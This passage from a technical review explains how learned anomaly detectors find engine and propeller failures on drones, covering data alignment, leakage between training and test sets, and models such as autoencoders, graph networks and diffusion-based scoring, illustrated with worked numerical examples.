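ALFA is the only fixed-wing set among the eleven, so it matters most for the running example. Its 23 engine failures include only 362 seconds of flight after the engine stops, or about 16 seconds each. That is long enough to test whether an alarm comes within the 6.5 seconds worked out earlier, but it covers only about a quarter of a glide from 120 metres. All 23 failures are sudden and complete, and all happened to one type of model plane at one airport near Pittsburgh. *Low-sample supervised fault diagnosis for fixed-wing UAVs based on multi-scale adaptive state-aware* uses another public fixed-wing set, in which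 ground commands reduce a control surface's effectiveness in steps from 90 to 30 percent. These faults are graded, unlike ALFA's, but they don't involve the engine.

UAV-SEAD is far larger and its anomalies are real. In one flight, the thrust rose to its limit and the current spiked, yet the drone kept sinking. A partial loss of engine power would cause a similar mismatch between command and response on a plane. Such cases are a small part of the set, though. Experts marked about two and a half of the 52 hours as anomalous, and only 13 minutes of that as mechanical or electrical. The aircraft flew mostly indoors, and satellite position is available for less than five hours. At one engine failure per 1,000 hours, 52 hours of flight would contain 0.05 failures on average.

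Simulation can supply many examples of failures, but RflyMAD shows that a model trained on them can perform poorly on real flights. Le and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect when one motor of a hovering quadcopter had lost 15 percent of its thrust. After training only on simulated flights, it classified 56 to 63 percent of real samples correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent. Adding 40 real samples to the training data raised that to about 96 percent. The improvement may be overstated, because pieces of the same flight could have ended up in both training and testing. The team drew 600 real samples at random from a collection with 497 real flights, so some samples must share a flight.

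### Preparing the recordings

A detector needs a table with one row per moment and one column per sensor. Flight logs have to be converted into that form, and each step of the conversion can remove evidence of a failure.

Sensors record at different rates, so the builder first aligns their readings. ALFA contains 20 to 25 readings a second for airspeed and pitch, 4 or 5 for satellite position, and 2 or 3 for estimated wind. *AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts every channel on a common grid of 10 rows a second. *Anomaly Detection of UAV State Data Based on Single-class Triangular Global Alignment* (2023) divides ALFA flights into quarter-second intervals and picks one reading at random from each. Two readings in the same row can then be almost a quarter of a second apart, which is enough to mix up the order of a quick command and its response.

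The common rate also affects which faults remain visible. A recording preserves only vibrations slower than half its sampling rate. *Propeller Damage Detection* (Torre, Pose and Giribet, 2025) used its autopilot's recording rate of 222 readings a second, which was fast enough to capture propeller vibration peaks at 57 and 83 cycles a second on two of its quadcopters. A grid of 10 rows a second cannot represent either peak. It would still show an engine failure through airspeed and height, which change over seconds, but it would lose any vibration that warned of the failure.

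If separate computers wrote the logs, their clocks may disagree. Liew and colleagues align two logs by shifting one in time until the signals that should match are most strongly correlated. This corrects a constant offset but not drift, which occurs when a clock runs fast or slow. They considered drift negligible over ten minutes.

Alignment leaves gaps that the builder has to fill. A common method is to draw a straight line between neighbouring readings, which uses information from the future. Suppose the log has a throttle reading of 50 percent at one moment and 100 percent half a second later. The filled-in value a tenth of a second after the first reading is 60 percent, so the table shows the throttle opening 0.4 seconds before the aircraft's computer received the second reading. A detector tested on that table will seem faster than it is. Wei and colleagues fill gaps in this way and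 say that use in flight would need a method that uses only past data.

Repeating the last reading avoids this problem but makes a dead sensor look like a steady one. Li, Liew and colleagues, in *Data-driven Anomaly Detection for Quadcopter UAV Indoor Flight Platform*, found flat stretches at both ends of their signals after filling. A gap may itself be the failure, so it is safer to repeat the last reading only for a limited time and add a column that gives its age. Dropping channels that never change, as the 2023 ALFA study does, is also risky because a stuck sensor's readings never change either.

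Many builders then remove take-off from the data. Torre and colleagues removed both take-off and landing because air flows differently near the ground. Li and colleagues used the autopilot's "landed" signal to remove only the time before flight. This is safer than cutting a fixed period, because discarding the first 20 seconds of every flight would remove the first 60 metres of a climb at 3 metres per second, where an engine failure leaves the least height for a glide. *Building causal models for finding actual causes of unmanned aerial vehicle failures* cites a survey of 152 civil drone incidents in which events during take-off and cruise were among the three most frequent categories.

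Cutting the first 20 seconds makes even less sense on ALFA, whose processed recordings start once the plane is already flying autonomously. It would discard up to 16 of the 66 minutes of normal flight, and it could hide a period when the detector may miss failures. The model in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) needs at least 8 seconds to settle, and a test that skips the first 20 seconds would not show what happens if the engine stops in that time.

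Next, the builder cuts each flight into windows and labels them. Wei and colleagues use 9.6-second windows, with a new one starting every 0.8 seconds. A window that lies entirely after an engine failure ends at least 9.6 seconds after it, past the 6.5-second limit, so the detector has to recognise the failure from windows that still include normal flight. Their labelling rule also marks a window as anomalous if an anomaly begins within 1.2 seconds after the window ends. This is reasonable for faults that develop gradually, but in ALFA the engine is switched off deliberately, so the rule rewards the model for raising an alarm before there is a fault to detect.

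The accuracy of a failure label depends on the recorded onset, the moment when the failure began. ALFA's label updates about five times a second, so it can be up to 0.2 seconds late, which hardly matters for an engine failure. UAV-SEAD marks stretches that experts judged abnormal, but their start times aren't claimed to be exact, so they can't be used to measure detection delay. The Tokyo set has no onset because the propellers were already damaged at take-off. For a slow fault such as a clogging filter, the dataset's builder has to choose whether the label marks when the defect began, when it first affected the data or when it became dangerous, and should record the choice.

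### Keeping training and test flights apart

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into training, so that the test score overstates how well the detector will do on new flights. Overlapping windows are the usual cause. With the window lengths above, each window shares 92 percent of its data with the next. If a builder assigns 80 percent of windows to training at random, about 96 percent of the test windows will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and the model can score well by memorizing these near-copies.

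Even when windows don't overlap, a model can recognise which flight they came from by the battery's charge, the temperature, the wind or a small sensor offset. Li and colleagues combined three healthy flights into one training set and found that they could still tell the flights apart in their models' compressed versions of the data. In the Tokyo set, every window of a flight has the same label, so a model that recognises the flight can label the window correctly without detecting the fault. Liew and colleagues therefore kept all of each flight's data in either the training set or the test set. That still leaves some clues if flights with the same fault took place in one session.

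Scaling can also leak information from the test flights into training. Builders usually subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and they should compute both from the training flights only.

Each way of splitting the data tests a different claim. Training on the early part of each flight and testing on the rest shows whether a detector keeps working later in the same flight, as the battery drains and the weather changes. This split needs a gap at the boundary at least as long as a window, or neighbouring windows will leak data between the training and test sets. It suits ALFA badly because each recording has at most one fault, near the end, which would leave almost no failures for training. Training on older flights and testing on those from a later month is more useful to an operator because it also shows the effect of wear and repairs.

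Putting each flight entirely in either the training set or the test set checks whether the detector works on a new flight of a familiar aircraft. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, split ALFA this way. The model can still train on engine failures produced by the same software command as those in the test set. Withholding every engine failure from training is a harder test, and closer to the case where a detector encounters a kind of failure that nobody recorded.

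Wei and colleagues tested one method on UAV-SEAD under three splits to measure how much the choice of split matters. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the method ranks anomalous windows above normal ones. It was 0.75 when they split each flight by time without a gap, 0.61 with a gap of at least 10.8 seconds, and 0.64 with whole flights held out. Leakage probably explains part of the drop, but the gap also removed about two-thirds of the anomalous test windows, so the tests differed in difficulty too.

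Splitting the data by airframe tests whether the detector works on an aircraft it wasn't trained on. Torre and colleagues trained a network on one quadcopter and tested it on a heavier one with larger, slower propellers. They rescaled the vibration frequencies by 57/83, or 0.69, to align the two aircraft's main peaks, and accuracy rose from 95 to 99 percent. The method failed on a six-rotor drone, where the network labelled the whole flight either healthy or damaged, regardless of the propellers' condition. ALFA has only one type of airframe, so it cannot be used for this test on engine failures.

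### Stating the operational domain and finding its gaps

The detector's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the running example, a builder might specify a single-engine electric plane with a 2-metre wingspan, with or without a 500-gram payload, flying in winds up to 10 metres per second, from the start of the climb to the start of the landing approach, with airspeed, position and inertial data arriving at least 10 times a second. Each limit has to be something a person or the aircraft can check, so "normal weather" is too vague.

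The builder then counts the recordings in each combination of conditions. The numbers below are invented, but the total of 23 engine failures matches ALFA's. Light wind is up to 5 metres per second, and strong wind is 5 to 10.

| Flight phase and fault | Light wind, no payload | Light wind, payload | Strong wind, no payload | Strong wind, payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, no fault | 40 | 22 | 9 | 3 |
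| Climb, engine failure | 2 | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** |
| Climb, partial power loss | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** |
| Cruise, no fault | 40 | 22 | 9 | 3 |
| Cruise, engine failure | 14 | 5 | 2 | **empty** |
| Cruise, partial power loss | 6 | **empty** | 1 | **empty** |

In this collection, 10 of the 24 combinations of wind, payload, flight phase and fault have no flights, including every combination with partial power loss in a climb. Checking one condition at a time would miss these gaps, because there are flights in both winds, with and without payload, in both phases and with every fault. Combinations with only one or two flights are little better than empty ones, because a single gust or an unusual pilot could account for whatever the detector learns from them.

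The combinations matter because the conditions interact. A healthy plane needs more throttle to cruise when it is loaded, and so does an unloaded plane that has lost some of its power. A detector trained mostly on unloaded flights could therefore raise false alarms whenever the plane carries a payload. If the builder loosens the threshold to stop those alarms, the detector could miss a real loss of power. Torre and colleagues saw a related effect in a quadcopter. When they moved its battery backwards without changing its weight, accuracy fell from 99 to 93 percent.

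A builder can fill an empty cell by flying it, starting at a height that leaves room to recover. Simulation can help choose which cells to fly first, but the RflyMAD result is a reason to include some real flights before relying on simulation. If a cell is too dangerous to fly, such as an engine failure low in a climb with a payload in strong wind, the operator can exclude it from the domain and keep the drone out of those conditions. Splitting the grid into three height bands and adding a second airframe would turn these 24 cells into 144, so each condition the operator can rule out saves a lot of flying.

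## Detecting an engine failure from departures from predicted flight

Most learned detectors for drones use a model trained on recordings of normal flight to estimate what the sensors should read. During a flight, the detector compares these estimates with the actual readings and combines the differences, called residuals, into a score. A high score means only that the aircraft no longer behaves as it did in the recordings.

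The model can be a forecaster, which takes past readings and predicts the next ones, or a reconstructor, which takes a whole window, compresses it and tries to reproduce it. Villaboni, Bazzani and colleagues, in *Transformer-Based Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, use a common score, the mean squared residual:

s = (1 / (L × C)) × Σ (x − x̂)²

Here L is the number of rows in the window, C is the number of channels (sensor readings and commands), x is a reading and x̂ is the model's value for it. The sum covers every row and channel, and the detector raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. Builders rescale the channels first so that an altitude error in metres doesn't outweigh a pitch error in radians.

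### From readings to a score

Suppose the drone is holding altitude at 20 metres per second, with its throttle at 50 percent, when the engine stops. A very simple forecaster has learned that, in level flight, each percentage point of throttle above 50 adds 0.02 metres per second to the airspeed over the next second. Without thrust, the drone loses about 1 metre per second of airspeed every second while the autopilot opens the throttle.

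| Second after failure | Throttle command | Predicted airspeed (m/s) | Measured airspeed (m/s) | Residual (m/s) | Scaled and squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20.0 | 19.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 70% | 19.4 | 18.0 | −1.4 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 19.0 | 17.0 | −2.0 | 16.0 |

Each prediction starts from the last measured airspeed. The final column shows the residual divided by 0.5 metres per second, an assumed typical error in normal flight, and then squared. The residual grows even though the drone slows at a constant rate, because the autopilot keeps commanding thrust that the engine doesn't produce.

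The autopilot is holding altitude, so a second channel, for altitude, adds almost nothing to the score. Its residuals are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 metres and its typical error is 0.5 metres, so its three terms are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. The six terms add up to 28.1, which gives a score of 4.7. In normal flight the score would average 1.

Averaging over many channels can hide this signal, so the choice of channels can matter more than the choice of network. Villaboni and colleagues use 30 channels. If the failure left 28 of them unaffected, the same three seconds would score only 1.2, compared with 4.7 for two channels. Scores that average more terms also vary less in normal flight, but not by enough to make up for the difference. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, 4.7 is more than six standard deviations above normal for two channels, while 1.2 is less than two above normal for thirty.

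### A linear model refitted in flight

The simplest learned detector needs no training before take-off. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, who also recorded ALFA, describe it in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*. It fits a linear model during the flight by recursive least squares, a method that adjusts the model's coefficients slightly after each reading. The inputs are the roll and pitch that the autopilot commands, and the training target is the aircraft's response, including the error between commanded and measured angles. About 25 times a second, the detector predicts the newest response from the last second of data and then updates the model:

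e = y − φᵀθ

L = Cφ / (1 + φᵀCφ)

new θ = θ + L × e

new C = C − LφᵀC

In these equations, y is the measured response, e is the residual, φ lists the recent inputs and outputs, θ holds the coefficients, and C (here a matrix) describes how uncertain the coefficients are. With one coefficient and φ = 1, the gain L becomes C / (C + 1), the same as the Kalman gain K with a measurement variance of 1. The more uncertain the model is, therefore, the more it changes after each reading. The score is e divided by the standard deviation of past errors, and the alarm threshold is 4.5. The computing load is small, since a model with 50 coefficients needs several thousand multiplications per update.

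In 22 test flights, the detector caught all seven engine failures, after 2.28 seconds on average and 3.37 seconds at most. Both times are well within the 6.5 seconds available in the running example, and the detector used neither throttle nor airspeed as inputs. In one flight the alarm came from the roll error, possibly because a stopped motor no longer twists the airframe. But seven failures is a small sample, and a detector that misses a third of engine failures would still catch seven in a row about one time in 17.

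The false alarms are a bigger problem. Two occurred in 29 minutes of flight, or about four an hour, and chance alone could explain most of them. If errors follow a bell curve, about one in 145,000 exceeds the threshold of 4.5 standard deviations. Four signals checked 25 times a second produce 360,000 errors an hour, so two or three an hour would exceed the threshold on a healthy drone.

A linear model also fails when the relation between command and response is strongly nonlinear, or when the commands hardly vary, as in a long, straight cruise, because it then has little to learn from. Keipour and colleagues warn that the model assumes sudden failures and may not detect gradual ones.

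### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reconstruct its input. A ten-second window of data from ten channels, sampled ten times a second, contains 1,000 numbers. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces them to a code of perhaps ten numbers, and the second half, the decoder, expands the code back to 1,000. The network is trained only on data from normal flights, and the anomaly score is the mean squared difference between input and output. With 100 units in the layer on each side of the code, one window takes about 200,000 multiplications, which a small onboard computer can easily handle.

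The code is too small to store every reading separately, so the network has to use relations between channels. In the running example, a healthy drone in level flight has a forward acceleration, in metres per second squared, equal to its throttle above the cruise setting, in units of 50 percentage points. A code of one number can therefore describe both. At full throttle, the pair (throttle, acceleration) is (1, 1), which the network reproduces exactly. With a dead engine, full throttle gives (1, −1). The nearest point the network can produce is (0, 0), so the mean squared residual is 1.

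In the same example, if the engine fails while the throttle is closed, the readings are (−1, −1), the same as on a healthy drone that is slowing down. However much it is trained, a detector with only these two signals cannot detect the failure until the throttle opens again.

*A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian et al., 2026) reviews earlier detectors of this type. One used an autoencoder on vibration data to find propeller faults on a six-rotor drone without labelled fault data. It was highly accurate, but only in a controlled laboratory.

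### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads one row of data at a time and keeps a summary of earlier rows. The most common type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. When used as a forecaster, an LSTM is trained to predict later readings from past readings and commands, and the squared prediction error is the anomaly score. With 64 memory units and ten input channels, it needs about 19,000 multiplications per row.

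A transformer compares all parts of a window with one another and learns how much weight, or attention, to give each comparison. Villaboni and colleagues train Sentinel, a transformer built for forecasting, to reconstruct windows of 100 rows. Sentinel groups the rows into 12 overlapping patches, so it compares 144 pairs of patches instead of 10,000 pairs of rows. It still needs much more computation than the other networks. One conventional transformer layer at the largest width they tried, 512 units, takes about 38 million multiplications for 12 patches. They ran their experiments on a desktop graphics card.

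The evidence that Sentinel can detect engine failures is indirect. It beat four other networks on average across five datasets from spacecraft, computer servers and a water treatment plant, but the paper gives no detection score for ALFA. It instead compares the network's attention before and after the engine failures. Ground speed featured in 147 notable patterns during failures, against 86 in normal flight. This comparison might help an engineer see which relations the failure disturbed, but it doesn't show how many failures the network would detect, or how soon.

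Forecasters often miss engine failures because they predict too short a time ahead. At 25 readings a second, the drone with the dead engine loses only 0.04 metres per second of speed between readings, far less than the typical forecast error of 0.5 metres per second. Over two seconds it loses 2 metres per second, which stands out. But a longer forecast is harder to get right on a healthy drone, because a turn or a gust may begin in the meantime. The detector can at least account for the turn if it waits until the two seconds are over and gives the forecaster the commands issued during them, but waiting delays detection.

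### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder produces a range of plausible codes for each window instead of a single one. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the decoder reconstructs the window from a random draw. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve:

½ × Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

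The decoder can also output an expected error d for each reading. The score for a residual r is then ½(r/d)² + ln d, leaving out a constant. An airspeed residual of 2 metres per second scores 7.3 if d is 0.5, as in smooth cruise, but only 1.2 if d is 2, as in a gusty climb. This can prevent false alarms in rough air, but it can also hide a failure if the network outputs a large d for strange readings. Averaging the score over 20 random draws multiplies the decoder's computation by 20.

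### How a fault can disappear from the residual

A reconstructor can miss faults because it reproduces its input too well. If the code in the two-signal example had two numbers instead of one, the network could copy any input, and the dead engine's (1, −1) would leave no residual. Large networks can come close to this even with a small code, because the patterns they learn from normal flight can often describe faulty flight too. Training on normal data does not penalise a network for reconstructing faulty flight well. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that a network is a better detector, and the network with the lowest error may be the one that hides the most faults.

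One remedy is a smaller code, but if it is too small, the network also fails to reproduce rare, healthy manoeuvres and raises false alarms. Another is to hide one channel at a time and make the network infer it from the others. If the network has to infer the acceleration from a full throttle setting, it cannot copy the measured −1.

A forecaster can adapt to a fault, even though it cannot copy a reading it has not yet received. Suppose it predicts that airspeed will change by the same amount each second as it did in the second before. If the engine stops while airspeed is steady, and the drone then slows by 1 metre per second every second, the residual is −1 metre per second in the first second and zero after that. The residual can therefore trigger an alarm only in the first second.

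Models that refit themselves in flight can absorb a slow fault in the same way. If an engine loses 1 percent of its thrust per minute for 20 minutes, the autopilot must raise the throttle to 62.5 percent to hold 20 metres per second. A model fixed before the flight would predict an acceleration of 0.25 metres per second squared at that throttle. Because the drone's speed is constant, the residual is also 0.25, which is too small to notice in one reading but is five times the typical error of an average over 100 independent readings. A model that adapts over about a minute has already adjusted to most of the lost thrust, so its residual is only about 0.01.

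The builder can keep a second copy of the model that stays fixed after the start of the flight, and compare the two models. The builder can also monitor the model's coefficients. An earlier method that Keipour and colleagues cite refits its model on batches of 500 samples and looks for differences between the coefficients. Both approaches must allow for harmless changes, such as a dropped payload.

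### Training on normal flights or on labelled faults

A supervised classifier trains on windows of flight data labelled "normal", "engine failure", "stuck aileron" and so on, to predict the label or the size of the fault. It can learn which departures from predicted flight matter, whereas a detector trained only on normal flight may react as strongly to an unusual but harmless gust as to a fault. The classifier can also help identify which component has failed, which a single anomaly score cannot do.

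Sarker and colleagues show that this can work well on known faults. They cut 5 to 20 percent off the propeller blades of a six-rotor drone, one rotor at a time, and flew it outdoors in calm wind. Their network takes ten-second windows of data from 18 channels, including position, speed, rotation and the speed of each rotor, and estimates the damage to all six propellers. For each rotor, more than 99 percent of estimates were within one percentage point of the actual damage, and all six estimates were that close in 96 percent of windows.

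These figures probably overstate how well the network would perform on a new flight, because Sarker and colleagues divided sliding windows between training and test sets at random. They say the network still needs testing on unseen faults, such as 30 percent blade damage. In another study they review, a classifier trained partly on simulated data located the damaged rotor more than 99 percent of the time in simulation but only 76 percent in real indoor flights.

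New faults are a problem for any classifier with a fixed list of labels. If the only labels are "normal", "engine failure" and "stuck aileron", the network must assign one of them to a loose propeller, possibly with high confidence. A detector trained on normal flight is more likely to flag the loose propeller if the fault changes a relation the model learned. However, this approach depends on the training recordings really being normal. If a worn bearing was already vibrating in every training flight, the detector will treat that vibration as healthy.

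The two approaches can also work together. Sarker and colleagues describe a system for small drones in which an autoencoder first detects an anomaly and a classifier then identifies the cause. The system detected more than 90 percent of anomalies, and the classifier was right in 85 to 88 percent of cases in experiments. On the engine-out drone, such a system could raise a general warning for an unknown fault and start the automatic glide only when the classifier identifies an engine failure.

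### Adding physical knowledge

Physics can tell a detector which differences between flights don't matter. A dead engine shows up as lost speed or lost height, depending on the autopilot, but the energy per kilogram, ½V² + gh, falls at almost the same rate in both cases:

- Holding altitude: 20 × (−1) = −20 watts per kilogram.
- Holding airspeed: 9.8 × (−2) = −19.6 watts per kilogram.

At cruise throttle, a healthy engine would keep the drone's energy rate at zero. A detector that receives the difference between the measured and expected energy rates therefore doesn't have to learn both patterns separately. Air sinking at two metres per second has the same effect on a healthy drone for a while as an engine failure, so this difference alone cannot establish that the engine has failed.

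Engineers can also feed a physical model's predictions into a network alongside the sensor readings, or penalize the network during training for outputs that break a physical law. *Physics-Guided Neural Network Model for Aeroengine Control System Sensor Fault Diagnosis* does both with an LSTM that predicts an engine's readings, then classifies the residuals. This helps distinguish a faulty sensor from a real change in the engine's state.

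*Physical information embedded dual residual network for UAV actuators fault diagnosis* (Lv, 2026) describes a network that uses built-in information about the drone's motion. Two residual channels pick out the signs of minor faults, and a transformer classifies them. Accuracy stayed above 96 percent on ALFA and a second fixed-wing dataset, and the physical information helped most clearly with noisy data. The network is a supervised classifier, so the result applies to labelled faults. Accuracy also doesn't measure detection delay or false alarms per hour.

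Sarker and colleagues use physics less directly. They first tested their design on 200 simulated flights from a model of the drone's aerodynamics and controls, then retrained the network from scratch on real flights. They leave combining physics and learning in one detector to future work.

A weaker physical assumption can be enough to estimate the size of a fault. Huang, Zhu and Kopsaftopoulos (2026), in *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis*, assume that vibration changes smoothly as more of a blade tip goes missing. Their linear model predicts each accelerometer or gyroscope reading from the previous ones, with coefficients that depend on k, the damage in millimetres. The software finds the k that gives the smallest prediction errors, then divides it by its estimated uncertainty. If the ratio is too large to be due to chance, the software reports a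 damaged propeller. It identifies which one by checking which motor's model leaves prediction errors with no pattern.

Huang and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone outdoors 18 times, with up to 10 millimetres cut from a propeller on one of three motors. Models fitted to four seconds of data detected the damage consistently, with a few false alarms. Combining 20 segments per model made them more reliable. The test segments came from the same flights as the training segments, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a new day.

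They also calculated a probability for every possible damage size, which should help an operator judge how far to trust the estimate. For one motor with 10 millimetres missing, the estimates from one accelerometer channel averaged 5.2 millimetres and varied by only about 0.4 between segments, while the simpler least-error method gave 9.95. The probability curves in such cases often had several peaks, because different damage sizes fit the data almost equally well. Restricting the calculation to 6 to 10 millimetres fixed the error, but that requires knowing roughly how damaged the propeller already was, which an operator wouldn't know after a sudden strike.

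### Slow recovery as a warning of lost control

A drone can also come close to losing control while it still flies its route accurately. *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, describes a way to look for this by measuring how slowly a drone recovers from small disturbances. The method needs no model of the aircraft or the fault.

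The method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly as they approach instability. In the simplest case, a disturbance x shrinks at each time step:

next x = a × x + noise

The coefficient a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. After three steps, 12.5 percent remains if a is 0.5, and about 73 percent if a is 0.9. If a is 1, the system no longer recovers. The correlation between each reading and the next estimates a, so a rise towards 1 is a warning that the system is recovering more slowly.

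The researchers apply this to the speed of each rotor, which reflects both the controller's effort and the drone's response. They take 500 readings a second, subtract a short moving average to remove slow trends, and calculate the correlation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. An undamaged drone scores about 0.5 with these settings.

An autonomous quadcopter made 247 flights of about a minute each, with 0, 10 or 15 percent damage to one propeller. The flights included hovering, circles and sharper manoeuvres, some in wind from a large fan. This drone consistently lost control at 30 percent damage, and sometimes did so at 15 percent in demanding manoeuvres. At 10 percent it still followed its path closely, but the correlation had already risen. A pilot flew a second quadcopter in 120 hovering flights. Its controller tolerated 55 percent damage, and its correlation also rose with damage.

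The effect is well established on average but too weak for an alarm based on one flight. The researchers took the median correlation for each rotor in each flight. A randomly chosen value from flights with 15 percent damage was higher than one from undamaged flights 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At 10 percent damage, the figure was 59 percent. These comparisons include the undamaged rotors, which makes the effect look smaller. Wind also raised the correlation, so 10 percent damage was hard to distinguish from a change in the weather.

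The indicator doesn't identify the cause or measure how close the drone is to losing control, and it needs a reference from the same drone when healthy. Van Beers and colleagues calculated it after the flights and included only flights that ended without a crash, 247 in total. Their statistics therefore show that damage slows recovery, but not how many seconds of warning a pilot would get. *Loss-of-Control Detection of a Quadrotor Using Critical Slowing Down Theory*, another Delft study, combines such indicators with the delay between a command and the motor's response, and applies them to two kinds of control loss, including one that starts with a fast spin.

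For the fixed-wing drone, this method would probably be little help when the engine stops without warning, because no gradual change comes first and the aircraft can be stable in the glide that follows. It could be more useful for detecting slow damage to the control surfaces, which an adaptive model might learn to treat as normal, but the Delft experiments covered only quadcopters.

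## Detecting deviations that show only across several sensors

Suppose throttle and forward acceleration have a correlation of 0.9 on a healthy drone, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If each reading is measured in standard deviations from its normal average, +2 on both is ordinary, because the aircraft speeds up when the throttle opens. If the engine has stopped and the autopilot opens the throttle, the throttle reading may be +2 and the acceleration reading −2. Separate limits on each channel cannot distinguish these cases, because an acceleration reading of −2 is as common as one of +2.

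The Mahalanobis distance can. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the average of normal flight, after allowing for the way the channels vary together:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the current readings, μ holds their normal averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each channel varies and how it varies with the others. For two scaled channels a and b with correlation r, the formula becomes

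D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.9, readings of +2 and +2 give D² = 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2, so D is 2.1. Readings of +2 and −2 give D² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so D is 8.9. If the data follow a bell curve, about one normal pair of readings in eight has a D above 2.1, and practically none reaches 8.9.

### Choosing the channels to compare

*Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance* (Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka, 2010) applied the measure to 56-channel recordings from a commercial drone. A covariance matrix for all 56 channels has 1,596 separate entries to estimate, while one for two channels has three. The researchers therefore searched a normal flight for groups of channels that depend on each other, and used two channels from the result. They also tried four correlated channels and a set of unrelated channels. The table shows the share of normal readings that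 each version wrongly flagged.

| Recording | Two correlated channels | Four correlated channels | Unrelated channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight used to build the detector | 0.71% | 3.97% | 2.06% |
| Another normal flight | 0.17% | 1.19% | 34.29% |
| Flight with a sensor fault | 0.10% | 21.81% | 60.17% |

A detector does badly on unrelated channels because any new flight is likely to differ from the recorded one in something harmless, such as altitude or heading. Correlated channels give the detector a relation that should hold on every flight. Even so, flagging 0.17 percent of readings produces about 61 flags an hour at 10 readings a second, although these may cluster and cause fewer separate alarms.

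When one sensor's value fell rapidly to zero, the two-channel detector flagged 59 of the 64 time steps in the fault, but it flagged nothing when a sensor froze at an ordinary value. After Lin and colleagues switched from the readings to the changes between readings, the detector did not react to the frozen sensor until just before the sensor recovered. It also produced high distances during take-off and landing, when the channels behave differently than in cruise.

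Another limit of the distance is that it describes normal flight as a single cloud of points with straight-line relations between channels. But drag grows with the square of airspeed, and the relation between throttle and climb depends on speed, payload and bank angle. A graph neural network can learn curved relations like these while also learning which channels are related.

### How a graph network uses links between sensors

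In a graph neural network for sensor data, each node is a sensor or group of sensors, and a link between two nodes means the network uses one to predict the other. Deng and Hooi (2021) describe a widely used version, the Graph Deviation Network, in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) still uses it as a comparison method.

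The network learns a short list of numbers for each sensor, called an embedding, and links each sensor to those with the most similar embeddings. Links have a direction because throttle, for example, may help predict airspeed more than the reverse. To forecast a sensor's next value, the network combines the sensor's recent readings with those of its neighbours. It gives each neighbour an attention weight, which it recalculates for every window.

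Suppose the airspeed node gives a weight of 0.4 to its own history and 0.6 to throttle. The engine has just stopped, airspeed was at its normal average (0), and the throttle has opened to +3. Leaving out the network's later layers, the forecast for airspeed is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The measured value is −1, so the error is 2.8. The network subtracts the sensor's median error and divides by the interquartile range of its errors. If those are 0.3 and 0.5, the score is (2.8 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 5.

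The overall score is the highest score of any sensor. This keeps unaffected sensors from diluting the evidence of a dead engine, as they would in an average over 30 channels. But every added sensor is another source of false alarms.

Deng and Hooi tested the method on two experimental water plants, with 51 and 127 channels. In the larger plant, 97.5 percent of the time steps the method flagged were anomalous, but it found only 40 percent of all anomalous steps. Both figures fell when the researchers linked every sensor to every other, so choosing the links helped. The anomalies were attacks on pumps, valves and sensors, and a water plant changes far more slowly than an aircraft.

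### Diffuse to Detect: predicting added noise

Diffusion models usually generate images or other data by removing noise over many steps. *Diffuse to Detect* instead adds a little noise to the drone's readings once and computes an anomaly score from the noise a trained network predicts, without reconstructing the readings.

The software resamples ALFA's recordings to 50 rows a second and sorts the channels into 19 groups, each with 14 numbers. One group holds the wind estimate, another the satellite-measured velocity, and another the commanded and measured pitch. Each group is a node, and the network learns the links between nodes during training. The groups are not all independent sources of evidence, because some, such as global position and satellite-measured velocity, depend on the same satellite receiver.

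The software then adds noise to the current readings x:

x₁ = √ᾱ × x + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε

Here ε is a set of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and ᾱ is slightly below 1. If ᾱ is 0.99, each reading is scaled to 99.5 percent of its value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network predicts ε from x₁ and the recent history. During training on normal flight, the software adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between the predicted and true ε.

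A network trained this way learns the average noise that could have produced a given noisy reading. In normal flight, throttle and acceleration agree closely, so when a noisy pair disagrees, the added noise is usually the reason. When a dead engine causes the disagreement, the network still attributes it to noise and predicts an unusually large amount. *Diffuse to Detect* derives the relation from a statistical identity called Tweedie's formula:

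predicted noise ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ) × slope of log p(x₁)

Given the recent history, the density p is high where normal readings are common, and the slope of its logarithm is steep where they quickly become rare. If history is ignored for the two channels with a correlation of 0.9, an ideal network would on average predict noise of about 0.11 on each channel when the readings are +2 and +2. When the readings are +2 and −2, it would predict 1.8 and −1.8, which are about 17 times as large in magnitude.

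The slope differs from the density, though. Suppose normal flights contain many readings from level cruise and many from steady climb, but few in between. Halfway between the two groups the slope can be zero, so the predicted noise can be small even though such readings are rare. The formula is not guaranteed to hold far from the training data, because training did not test the network's predictions there.

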